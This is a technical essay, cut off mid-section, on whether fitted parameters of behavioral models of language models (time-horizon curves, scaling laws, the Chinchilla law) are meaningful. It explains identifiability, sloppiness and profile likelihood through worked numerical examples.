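# When the fitted parameters of behavioral models of language models can be trusted

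## What are behavioral models of language models, and what could their parameters mean?

A behavioral model of a language model is a formula that describes what the language model does, for instance how often it solves a task or which of two options it picks, and leaves out the computation that produces the behavior. Another name for it is a phenomenological model. The formula contains a few adjustable numbers, its parameters, and researchers set them by fitting: they look for the values that bring the formula closest to the behavior they observed. (Machine-learning researchers also use "parameters" for the billions of numbers that training adjusts inside the language model. "Weights" is the safer word for those.)

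The hope behind such formulas comes from the natural sciences. A fluid contains an enormous number of molecules, yet in simple experiments its density and viscosity are enough to describe how it flows. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest something similar for language models. They describe the error rate on long, repetitive tasks, such as adding large numbers, with two parameters instead of hundreds of billions of weights. They interpret one parameter as the rate of noise per token (a digit or word fragment that the language model handles as a unit) and the other as the number of wrong tokens that are plausible alternatives to the right one. They concede that physics has a mature theory of why such a reduction works and that the study of language models does not. Without that theory, anyone who interprets a fitted number as a fact about the language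 model needs other support for that interpretation.

### Fitting a small accuracy curve

Take an invented example. A language model attempts tasks of five lengths, where length means the time a skilled person needs, and makes 20 attempts at each. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and a standard formula for such a decline is the logistic curve:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

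Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of *t* minutes. The parameter *h* is the task length at which the language model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply that chance falls around *h*. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits the same formula to results on about 230 real tasks and publishes *h* as a language model's "50% time horizon". The table compares the invented results with the curve for *h* = 16 and β = 1.

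| Task length (minutes) | Successes in 20 attempts | Observed rate | Rate on the curve | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

A residual is the observed value minus the fitted one. Least squares picks the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. That sum is about 0.005 with *h* = 16 and about 0.055 with *h* = 32 and the same β, so 16 fits much better.

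The other common measure of fit is likelihood, the probability that the formula, with given parameter values, assigns to the observed data. The results in the table are about 26 times as probable with *h* = 16 as with *h* = 32. The likelihood is highest when *h* is 16 minutes and β is 0.99, which the table rounds to 1. The two methods often agree, but they weight errors differently. A failure on a task where the curve predicted near-certain success greatly lowers the likelihood but adds rather little to the squared error.

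Both methods return a single best value, but a second run of the experiment would return a slightly different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this variation as a range, computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions, provided the formula has the right form. For the hundred attempts in the table, the usual approximation puts *h* between roughly 9 and 27 minutes, a threefold range.

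When no simple approximation works, researchers use the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset at random from the old one, with replacement, so that some observations appear more than once and others drop out. They refit the formula, repeat this many times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the fitted values. METR draws groups of related tasks first, then tasks, then attempts, because related tasks are not fully independent evidence. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval accounts for chance in which tasks and attempts entered the dataset, but not for the possibility that the logistic curve is the wrong curve.

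### The main families

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss from its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. Loss measures how badly the language model predicts text, and it is low when the language model gives high probability to the words that come next. The parameters describe how fast loss falls with scale and, in many versions, a floor that loss stays above at any scale.

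In-context learning curves describe how a language model's performance improves as its prompt includes more worked examples, while its weights stay fixed. Some versions treat this improvement as belief updating, and their parameters are then interpreted as the language model's prior belief and the strength of the evidence in each example.

Some behavioral models describe how accuracy changes with task length, such as the logistic curve above and Raju and Netrapalli's formula. Researchers interpret the parameters of these models as a horizon, an error rate or a degree of reliability.

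Item response models, which come from educational testing, make the chance of a correct answer depend on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index uses this method to place language models and benchmarks on one scale, even when few of the language models have been tested on every benchmark.

Choice models estimate preferences, learning rates or degrees of randomness from a series of decisions. For example, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fits several competing learning formulas to the moves of people and language models in a game.

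Important decisions and forecasts depend on these parameters. Developers fit scaling laws to small training runs before they decide how to divide a large budget between model size and data, so a wrong exponent can waste much of the budget. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a language model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of its training, and discusses an OpenAI proposal that developers commit to common limits based partly on loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses and found that the decline was 7.1 times steeper after February 2026 than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an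 artifact of measurement. According to METR, changing a single parameter for which there is little data can move one well-known model's forecast for the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Developers can also misjudge the effects of safety training. If a fitted "caution" parameter rises after such training, the developer may conclude that the language model has become more cautious, even if the training only made its answers less random and the fitting procedure attributed the change to the wrong parameter.

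### Four claims that a fitted number may support

In rising order of strength, a researcher might claim that a fitted number:

1. summarises these data;
2. helps to predict new data;
3. is a stable property of the language model, which survives changes of prompt, test and fitting method;
4. corresponds to something that researchers can measure or change independently.

To show that a fitted number summarises the data, a researcher needs small residuals with no pattern and simulations from the fitted formula that resemble the real data. Published fits can fail this test. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic language model, whose fitted 50% horizon was 59 minutes although it succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take a person one to two hours. It had solved no tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and those failures pulled the fitted curve below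 the observed success rate on the one-to-two-hour tasks. A formula can also outperform its rivals and still describe the data poorly. In the game study, a reinforcement-learning formula did best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 under ordinary prompting, but simulations from it generally failed to reproduce how those language models had played.

Testing how well a formula predicts requires data that was not used to fit it, and a comparison with rival formulas. METR refitted its curve many times, each time leaving out one group of related tasks and then predicting the results on that group. The version that predicted best used one value of β for all language models. A version with a separate β for each language model can always fit the original data at least as well, because it has more free parameters, but it predicted the omitted results less well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026)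 applies the same kind of test to trends over time, ranking straight lines and accelerating curves by how well they predict points that were not used to fit them.

To test whether a parameter is stable, a researcher has to change the conditions, refit the model and check whether the estimate changes. Collecting new data from the same test under the same prompt is not enough. The most instructive example is a study of people, *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022). Its 291 participants, aged 8 to 30, did three learning tasks in one session, and the researchers fitted a learning formula to each task. One parameter, the learning rate, sets how far a single outcome shifts a person's estimate of what an option is worth. Its average after rewarded choices was 0.22 in the first task, 0.77 in the second and 0.07 in the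 third. Poor modelling does not explain these differences, because the researchers had compared many formulas for each task and checked that the best ones reproduced the participants' behavior. People with high learning rates in one task also did not reliably have high ones in another. The parameters for randomness in choice were more consistent across tasks, though still less consistent than the method would have allowed.

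The differences in learning rate between tasks are probably real, since a sensible person learns quickly where conditions change often and slowly where they do not. But the learning rate then describes a person in a particular task, and it is a mistake to quote it as a trait of the person. It is also a mistake to treat fits to language models as traits of the model, because they too can depend on the prompt and the task. In the game study, changing the prompting style changed even which formula best described GPT-4.1. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on its usual software and research tasks.

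The strongest claim about a fitted parameter is that it corresponds to something in the world. That claim needs evidence from outside the fit, either a separate measurement of the supposed quantity or an intervention that should change this parameter but not the others. Raju and Netrapalli's count of competing wrong tokens does not yet have such evidence. Their formula contains an exponent that governs how errors build up with length. They set it to 1 and report that one half fits comparably well but yields larger counts that are harder to interpret. Their preference for 1 is therefore based on how natural the counts look. A direct tally of the wrong tokens the language model nearly chose would be better evidence.

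Different causes can also produce the same fitted slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 (quoted by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests another cause. OpenAI's language models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from training in step-by-step reasoning, arriving a year later. Internal evidence is the right place to look for which explanation is correct, and METR did use some, but it describes much of what Anthropic redacted as open to several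 interpretations.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence

On its own, a close fit shows only that a formula summarises the data. The psychologists Roberts and Pashler made the classic case for this in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000). Researchers in their field had long supported mathematical theories by showing that the equations could match their results. Roberts and Pashler argue that a reader who sees only the match lacks three pieces of information.

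The first is how flexible the theory is. A polynomial with five coefficients passes exactly through all five success rates in the table above, but it could do the same for any other five, so its perfect fit carries no information about the language model. The second is how variable the data are. With 20 attempts, an observed rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to about three quarters, and many different curves fit within a range that wide. The third is how likely other outcomes were. Almost everyone expects success to fall from near 1 to near 0 as tasks go from one minute to four hours, and a logistic curve fits most smooth declines of that sort fairly well, so a good fit was nearly certain in advance and should change few minds.

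A close fit does not fill these gaps. A flexible formula fits the chance patterns in a dataset along with its regularities, and the chance patterns will not recur in new data. A fit under one prompt gives no information about behavior under another. Quite different parameter values can also sometimes fit equally well. Smith, Vasishth and Engbert (2024) warn in *Investigating parameter identifiability and "sloppiness" in a dynamical model of reading* that, when this happens, a fitted model's output can look reasonable even though its parameters are misleading.

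Roberts and Pashler knew of no lasting theory that had won its first support from good fits alone. Rodgers and Rowe proposed six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. The *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepts the three from outside psychology as good science because it was clear which observations those theories ruled out, so the data could plausibly have contradicted them. That reason supports Roberts and Pashler's original argument. The reply rejects the three psychological examples as flawed. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, develops the same standard, that a good fit is persuasive only if the theory could plausibly have failed the test.

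Judging a fit requires working out what the formula rules out, how firmly the data agree with it, and whether other plausible results would have contradicted it. By that standard, Raju and Netrapalli's fits are stronger evidence than most. They tested their formula on eight tasks and three language models with about 200,000 prompts. The obvious simpler formula, which gives every output token the same independent chance of error, did not fit well. Their own formula failed completely in one case, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they suspected that this language model was switching between methods of addition at different lengths. When they wrote a prompt that forced it to follow a single method, the formula fit its accuracy. The failure shows that the formula cannot fit every pattern of errors, and the later success supports their assumption that the formula applies only when a language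 model uses one consistent method. Neither result tests whether the second parameter represents the number of competing wrong tokens.

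## Can the data determine the parameter at all?

Different parameter values can fit the data equally well. A simple example is a straight line whose slope is a product, *y* = *abx*. The model predicts *y* = 6*x* when *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, but also when *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, or when *a* = 600 and *b* = 0.01. A researcher who collects more data can estimate the product *ab* more precisely but still can't determine *a* or *b* separately.

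### Changes that leave every prediction the same

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, unlimited data would allow only one value of it. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, write the condition as

$$y(p) = y(p') \;\Rightarrow\; p_i = p'_i$$

Here *p* and *p*′ are two complete sets of parameter values, and *y*(*p*) is everything observable that the formula predicts from *p*. The condition requires that any two sets that give identical predictions also agree on the parameter *p*ᵢ. A parameter fails this condition if even a single transformation changes it without changing any prediction. For *y* = *abx*, one such transformation multiplies *a* by some number and divides *b* by the same number.

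Data may not fully determine the parameters in formulas for language models' abilities. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) notes that flipping the parameters' signs or rescaling them can leave every predicted score unchanged. *Sloth* (2024) proposes a scaling law for several underlying skills and proves that even ideal data would determine the law's skill parameters only up to such a transformation.

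Such a transformation can be hard to spot. Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, discuss a common equation for a growing population of cells:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC\left(1 - \frac{C}{K}\right) - \delta C$$

In a model of cell growth, *C* is the density of living cells, *r* the rate at which they divide, δ the rate at which they die, and *K* sets how strongly crowding slows growth. The population follows the same curve with *r* = 0.45, δ = 0.15 and *K* = 3,900 as with *r* = 0.60, δ = 0.30 and *K* = 5,200, because only *r* − δ and *r*/*K* affect the curve and both are the same in the two cases. A researcher who counts only living cells therefore cannot tell whether the cells are dividing and dying quickly or doing both more slowly.

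The usual remedy is to hold one of the entangled parameters at a chosen value. Wieland and colleagues point out that this typically loses information about scale. If a researcher sets *a* = 1 in *y* = *abx*, the fit returns *b* = 6, but that 6 is still the value of the product *ab*. A better remedy is an experiment that changes only one of the parameters. Liu and colleagues consider lowering *K* by a known amount for part of the experiment, for instance by giving the cells fewer nutrients. The researcher can then use growth under the two conditions to estimate *r* and *K* separately. For a language model, the equivalent would be a change of prompt or task that should affect only one parameter.

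### Three curves that agree on the data

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it uniquely. *Forecasting Without Full Identification* (2026), a paper on blood-clot growth, warns that a solution that is unique for exact observations may not be stable when the observations are noisy. A parameter is practically identifiable only if the collected data, with their noise and limited range, confine it to a usefully narrow interval.

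A scaling law with a floor shows the difference. Suppose that the true loss of a language model with *N* weights is

$$L = 1.8 + \frac{480}{N^{0.35}}$$

and that a researcher trains models of three sizes, 10⁸, 10^8.5 (about 316 million) and 10⁹. The formula to fit is *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α, where *E* is the floor. Three exact losses would determine all three parameters. Now set the floor slightly wrong, at 1.7 or 1.9, and choose *A* and α so that the curve still passes through the losses at the smallest and largest sizes.

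| Floor *E* | *A* | Exponent α | Loss at 10⁸ | Loss at 10^8.5 | Loss at 10⁹ | Predicted loss at 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 185 | 0.29 | 2.561 | 2.315 | 2.140 | 1.81 |
| 1.8 (true) | 480 | 0.35 | 2.561 | 2.308 | 2.140 | 1.87 |
| 1.9 | 2,195 | 0.44 | 2.561 | 2.298 | 2.140 | 1.93 |

Only the middle loss distinguishes the curves, and it moves by about 0.007 in one direction and 0.010 in the other. If the measured losses vary by 0.01 from one training run to the next, the researcher cannot choose between an exponent of 0.29 and one of 0.44. But at a hundred times the largest size, the predictions differ by 0.12.

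Real scaling laws show the same pattern. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared independent estimates of one law, each based on 128 training runs at sizes from 4 to 34 million weights. The estimates agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two designs for the transformer (the standard architecture for language models), one with its normalization layers before a certain connection and one with them after it. The "after" design appeared to win at sizes beyond those tested when each design had its own fitted floor, but the "before" design stayed more efficient when they shared one. The researchers preferred the "before" design partly because it did better near the data, where the curves are most reliable.

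### The Jacobian and sloppy directions

The three curves are hard to distinguish because changes in one parameter can compensate for changes in the others. This compensation is visible in the Jacobian, a table with a row for each observation and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one predicted value changes with one parameter. In the example, raising *E* by 0.01 raises all three losses by 0.01. Raising *A* by 1% raises them by about 0.0076, 0.0051 and 0.0034, from the smallest size to the largest, and raising α by 0.001 lowers them by about 0.0140, 0.0100 and 0.0070. The effects of *A* and α are nearly proportional, so a rise in one can cancel most of a rise in the other, and a change in *E* can absorb most of what remains.

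The Fisher information matrix combines these sensitivities with the noise. If every observation has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the matrix is

$$F = \frac{J^{\mathsf T} J}{\sigma^2}$$

where *J* is the Jacobian. Each eigenvector of *F* is a recipe for changing several parameters together in fixed proportions. Its eigenvalue λ measures how quickly the predictions respond: a small step of length *s* along the eigenvector changes them by a total squared amount of about λ*s*², in units of σ². A large eigenvalue marks a stiff direction, which the data constrain well. A tiny one marks a sloppy direction, along which the parameters can move a long way before the fit gets noticeably worse.

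For the example, with *E*, ln *A* and α as parameters and the common factor 1/σ² left out, the eigenvalues are about 349, 0.21 and 0.00003. Along the sloppy direction, the floor *E*, the exponent α and *A* increase together. Moving from the top row of the table to the bottom row roughly follows this direction and multiplies *A* by twelve.

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews this pattern in fields from biochemistry to accelerator design. Its standard example is a sum of decaying exponentials. Slowing one decay and speeding up others leaves the total almost unchanged, so the data constrain certain combinations of rates but hardly constrain any single rate. In many complex models the eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly over many orders of magnitude, with no clear boundary between stiff and sloppy.

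Scaling laws are sums of exponentials in the logarithm of model size, so they have the same difficulty. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, consider a law with three power-law terms above a floor, which has seven parameters. They argue that fitting it to a narrow range of model sizes is severely ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the losses produce large errors in the parameters. To get a sound starting point for the fit, they take differences between losses. This removes the floor, *E*, and makes the calculation easier, but it adds no information about the curve. In the three-size example, the ratio of the two successive differences gives an exponent of 0.35 when the losses are exact, but an error of 0.01 in the middle loss shifts it to about 0.26 or 0.44.

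Sloppiness also depends on the experiment. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) argues that a formula with many parameters looks sloppy when the data record only collective behavior, but may not when each experiment isolates one parameter. A common cause of sloppiness in scaling studies is using the same ratio of data to model size in every training run. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that the Jacobian then has a direction in which changing the parameters barely changes the predictions for those runs.

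The eigenvalues depend on the units chosen for the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues give the example of expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz, which changes the matrix but not the predictions. Similarly, if the researcher fitting the scaling law counts model size in units of 316 million weights instead of single weights, the eigenvalues become about 4.0, 0.84 and 0.0007. The ratio of largest to smallest drops from about eleven million to under six thousand, although the curves, the data and the uncertainty about the floor stay the same. A wide spread of eigenvalues is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not give the range of values that a parameter could have.

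### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood does give such a range. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, proposed it in 2009 as a test for both kinds of identifiability. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit all the parameters and record the highest log-likelihood (the logarithm of the likelihood).
2. Choose one parameter and lay out a grid of values on both sides of its best estimate.
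3. Hold the parameter at each grid value in turn, refit all the others, and record the best log-likelihood attainable there.
4. Subtract each of these from the overall best, and plot the difference, the loss of fit, against the parameter.
5. For a 95% confidence interval, keep every value whose loss of fit is below 1.92.

The threshold of 1.92 comes from the chi-square distribution. When the formula is right and the data are plentiful, twice the loss of fit at the true parameter value approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, because the researcher holds one parameter fixed. A quantity with that distribution exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the loss of fit at the true value exceeds half of that, 1.92, only about 5% of the time. The interval therefore contains every parameter value that makes the observed data at least about one-seventh as probable as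 the best fit does.

With normal noise, the loss of fit is the increase in the sum of squared residuals divided by 2σ². The next table shows the profile of the floor *E* in the three-size example at three levels of noise. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the measured losses happen to lie exactly on the true curve. Each row uses values of *A* and α refitted to all three losses, so the exponents differ slightly from those of the curves that match only the end points.

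| Fixed floor *E* | Refitted exponent α | Loss of fit, σ = 0.002 | Loss of fit, σ = 0.01 | Loss of fit, σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 87 | 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 19 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1.7 | 0.29 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1.8 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.43 | 7.6 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | 0.57 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

At σ = 0.002 the profile is sharp. The loss of fit passes 1.92 quickly on both sides, and the interval for the floor runs from about 1.73 to 1.86.

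At σ = 0.02, the profile crosses the threshold when the floor rises to about 2.09. As the floor falls, the profile levels off at a height of about 1.46 and never reaches the threshold. The data therefore set an upper limit on the floor but no lower limit. We can rule out floors below zero only because we know independently that loss cannot be negative. Raue and colleagues call a parameter practically non-identifiable when it has a unique best value but its interval extends without end in at least one direction.

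If the researcher drops the middle size, the profile becomes flat below 2.14, because *A* and α can match the two remaining losses exactly for any floor in that range. The floor is structurally non-identifiable from two sizes, so the researcher would need a third size rather than more precise runs at the same two.

Wieland and colleagues count a parameter as practically identifiable whenever its confidence interval is finite, which is a weak requirement. In the σ = 0.01 column, the floor meets it with an interval from about 1.08 to 2.00, along which the refitted exponent goes from about 0.15 to 0.56. That estimate is too imprecise for planning a large training run.

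The refitted values are also worth plotting because they show which parameters compensate for each other. Raue and colleagues profiled a seven-parameter model of signalling inside cells and found that four of the profiles were flat. The measurements were in arbitrary units, which left the scale of some quantities undetermined. Plotting how the other parameters change along a flat profile can recover the relation between them, and comparing the predicted curves along that profile shows where a new measurement would help most.

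### Curvature and slices

Most software reports an interval that takes less computation than the profile. The software treats the loss of fit as a parabola around the best estimate, calculates the parabola's width from the Fisher information matrix, and gives the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the floor in the example, this interval compares with the profile as follows.

| Noise σ | Interval from curvature | Interval from profile |
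|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.74 to 1.86 | 1.73 to 1.86 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 to 2.11 | 1.08 to 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 1.18 to 2.42 | no lower limit, to 2.09 |

With little noise the two agree. With more noise, both ends of the curvature interval are too high. At σ = 0.02 it includes floors well above 2.14, the loss that the largest model has reached, and it gives a lower limit that the data do not support. Raue and colleagues explain that the curvature at a unique best fit always gives a finite interval, even when the true interval is infinite. Wang and Hao (2026), in *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling*, point out that the Fisher matrix also omits part of the curvature. In a model of HIV infection, they found that this omission could make the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty wrong by more than a factor of ten.

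In an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (Wang and Hao, 2025), a set of parameters is practically identifiable if and only if the Fisher matrix is invertible, which requires every eigenvalue to be above zero. Checking this is much faster than computing a profile. But the paper treats eigenvalues below 0.0001 as zero, so the floor example would fail if the researcher counts model size in single weights (smallest eigenvalue 0.00003) and pass if the researcher counts in units of 316 million weights (0.0007). A profile of the floor does not change with the units of model size, which is a good reason to prefer it when there is enough compute to run it.

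A slice takes even less computation than a profile, but it can make a parameter look much better determined than it is. It varies one parameter and leaves all the others at their best-fit values. In the example with σ = 0.01, a slice through the floor gives an interval from 1.79 to 1.81, about forty times narrower than the profile's. Changing the floor alone shifts all three predicted losses, so the fit quickly gets worse, while the profile lets *A* and α compensate. A graph's label does not always settle whether it shows a profile or a slice, so it helps to check whether the other parameters were refitted at each value. *SEAM* (2023), a model of eye movements in reading, describes its "profile log-likelihoods" as the result of varying parameter values and inspecting the likelihood, a description that fits a slice equally well.

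### Profiles and language-model data

Profile likelihood is an established tool in systems biology, but three searches of a large preprint archive found no study that applied it directly to data from language models. Smith and colleagues observe that identifiability and sloppiness have also received little attention in cognitive science.

Some studies of scaling laws come close to computing a profile. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, map all the fits whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best, without a chi-square threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) fixes the floor at 1.9, then refits the exponents with other plausible floors and finds that they change relatively little. To turn this check into a profile, a researcher would also record how much the fit worsens at each floor.

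That finding shows that the exponent doesn't always depend on the floor as strongly as the three curves suggest. If the observed losses are far above the floor, moving the floor by 0.1 changes the gap between them by only a few percent, and the exponent barely changes. But small errors in exponents can still greatly change an extrapolated result. The same paper estimates that AI training became 3,360 times more efficient over the period it covers. In one version of its calculation, changing the difference between two architectures' exponents by 25% in either direction gave estimates from 485 to 35,860 times.

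### What a profile takes for granted

A profile compares parameter values within one formula, so it doesn't show whether the formula itself is wrong. Suppose the researcher in the example leaves out the floor and fits *L* = *A*/*N*^α. At σ = 0.02 this simpler formula passes an ordinary test of fit on the three losses. The profile is sharp, giving an exponent of about 0.08 with an interval from 0.07 to 0.09, but the true exponent is 0.35, about four times as large. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that in practice leaving out the floor can easily make exponents look less than half their true size.

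The noise model matters as much. A researcher who enters σ = 0.002 when the true value is 0.02 will report a floor between 1.73 and 1.86 from data that set no lower limit on it. With three losses and three parameters, the residuals are zero and can't reveal the mistake, so the researcher has to estimate the noise from repeated training runs. The noise is also not always symmetric. Poorly chosen training settings can only raise a model's loss above the best it could have reached, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to those settings.

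A profile is also accurate only if the refit at each point finds the best fit available there. If the search stops too early at some grid values, the profile looks steeper than it is. If the first fit and the refits all miss the region of the best fit, they may be about equally poor, and the profile looks flat. Sudden jumps are a warning sign. Raue and colleagues traced jumps in two of their profiles to local optima, where a search settles because every small step makes the fit worse. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) describes a simple safeguard, which is to run each refit three times, starting from the overall best fit, the neighboring grid point and the original guess, and keep the best result. For harder problems, Loman and Baker used between 100 and 400 starting points for each fit in *Functional and parametric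 identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025).

A formula with a wide profile can still be useful for prediction. Transtrum and colleagues argue that predictions can be accurate even when the parameters are poorly known, if the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data. For example, the three curves all predict the true loss to within 0.007 at *N* = 10^8.75, which is between two of the observed sizes, and they separate only far outside the observed range. Researchers can test a forecast with what Wieland and colleagues call a prediction profile, which fixes a predicted value instead of a parameter and measures how well the formula can still fit the data.

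Estimating every sloppy parameter precisely may even be the wrong goal. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) argues that when a formula is only approximate, experiments designed to constrain its least important parameters can make its predictions worse, because the fit must then accommodate details the formula cannot describe. The paper presents the general version of this idea as speculation. The idea applies to researchers who want predictions, but does not help those who want to interpret the exponent itself.

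## Did the training runs vary the right quantities?

The scaling law in the last section's example had one input, model size. The best-known scaling law also includes the amount of training text. If every larger model is also trained on proportionally more text, the losses fall, but we can hardly tell which change lowered them.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed this law in 2022, and it shares its name with Chinchilla, a language model they trained:

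$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers usually call the floor, *E*, the irreducible loss. They interpret *A*/*N*^α as the loss added by limited size because, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, a model with too few weights cannot represent all the patterns in language. *B*/*D*^β is the loss added by limited data. The exponents set how quickly each term shrinks as *N* or *D* grows. The original estimates were roughly *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, *B* = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

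Developers need to know the two costs separately to plan a training run. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget buys either a larger model or more text. The predicted loss is lowest where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

and the best model size therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). With the original exponents that power is 0.45, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 2.8 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text.

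### When data grows in step with size

Many studies train all their models at one ratio of tokens to weights, often about 20, which Hoffmann and colleagues found to be a good use of compute. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) argue that a good ratio for training one model is a poor design for estimating a law. They call such a design collinear, because its runs all lie on a straight line *D* = *kN*. Substituting that into the law gives

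$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,k^{-\beta}}{N^{\beta}}$$

If α and β are equal, the two costs merge:

$$L = E + \frac{A + B\,k^{-\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

Now *A* and *B* affect the losses only through the sum in the numerator. At 20 tokens per weight and an exponent of 0.3, that sum is 563 whether *A* and *B* are both 400 or *A* is 200 and *B* is 891, so neither is structurally identifiable from these runs.

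Even if the exponents differ enough to separate the two terms with perfect data, real data may not be good enough. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio between the terms changes by only 15% as models grow from 100 million to 1 billion weights. Suppose the original estimates are exactly right and a researcher trains three models in this range at 20 tokens per weight. Suppose also that the researcher already knows both exponents, which makes the task easier, and fits only *E*, *A* and *B*. The table compares the true law with two false ones, each adjusted to match it at the smallest and largest models.

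| Law | *E* | *A* | *B* | Loss at 10⁸ | Loss at 10^8.5 | Loss at 10⁹ | Predicted loss at 10⁹ with 200 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only size matters | 1.82 | 876 | 0 | 3.486 | 2.945 | 2.580 | 2.58 |
| Both matter (true) | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 3.486 | 2.954 | 2.580 | 2.33 |
| Only data matters | 1.58 | 0 | 766 | 3.486 | 2.961 | 2.580 | 2.10 |

If losses vary by 0.01 between repeated runs, these three runs cannot show whether extra data helps at all. The false laws also have opposite implications, since one favors putting everything into size and the other favors putting everything into text. Part of the compensation comes from the floor, *E*, as it did in the last section. A fourth run, with 1 billion weights and 200 tokens per weight, would distinguish the three laws, since their predictions for it are more than 0.2 apart.

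The condition number measures how severe the problem is. It is the largest eigenvalue of *J*ᵀ*J* divided by the smallest, calculated here for *A* and *B* alone. For the three runs in the table it is about 1,750, so the worst-determined combination of *A* and *B* is about √1,750 ≈ 42 times as uncertain as the best-determined one. If β were 0.31, half as far from α, the condition number would be about 7,400, roughly four times as large.

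Kricheli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general and that, with a single ratio, the condition number for *A* and *B* grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. This happens because the columns of the Jacobian for *A* and *B* become proportional as the gap closes. The part of one column that is not a multiple of the other shrinks with the gap, and the eigenvalue shrinks with the square of that part. In numerical calculations with the exponents fitted as well, the condition number for all five parameters grew even faster, as the inverse sixth power of the gap.

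### Tests on trained models

To test how much this matters in practice, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 language models with 5 to 77 million weights on five collections of text. One set of runs used twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per weight. The other crossed ten model sizes with twelve dataset sizes, which gave ratios from well below 1 to about 55. They fitted four scaling laws to each set and predicted the losses of held-out models beyond the training range.

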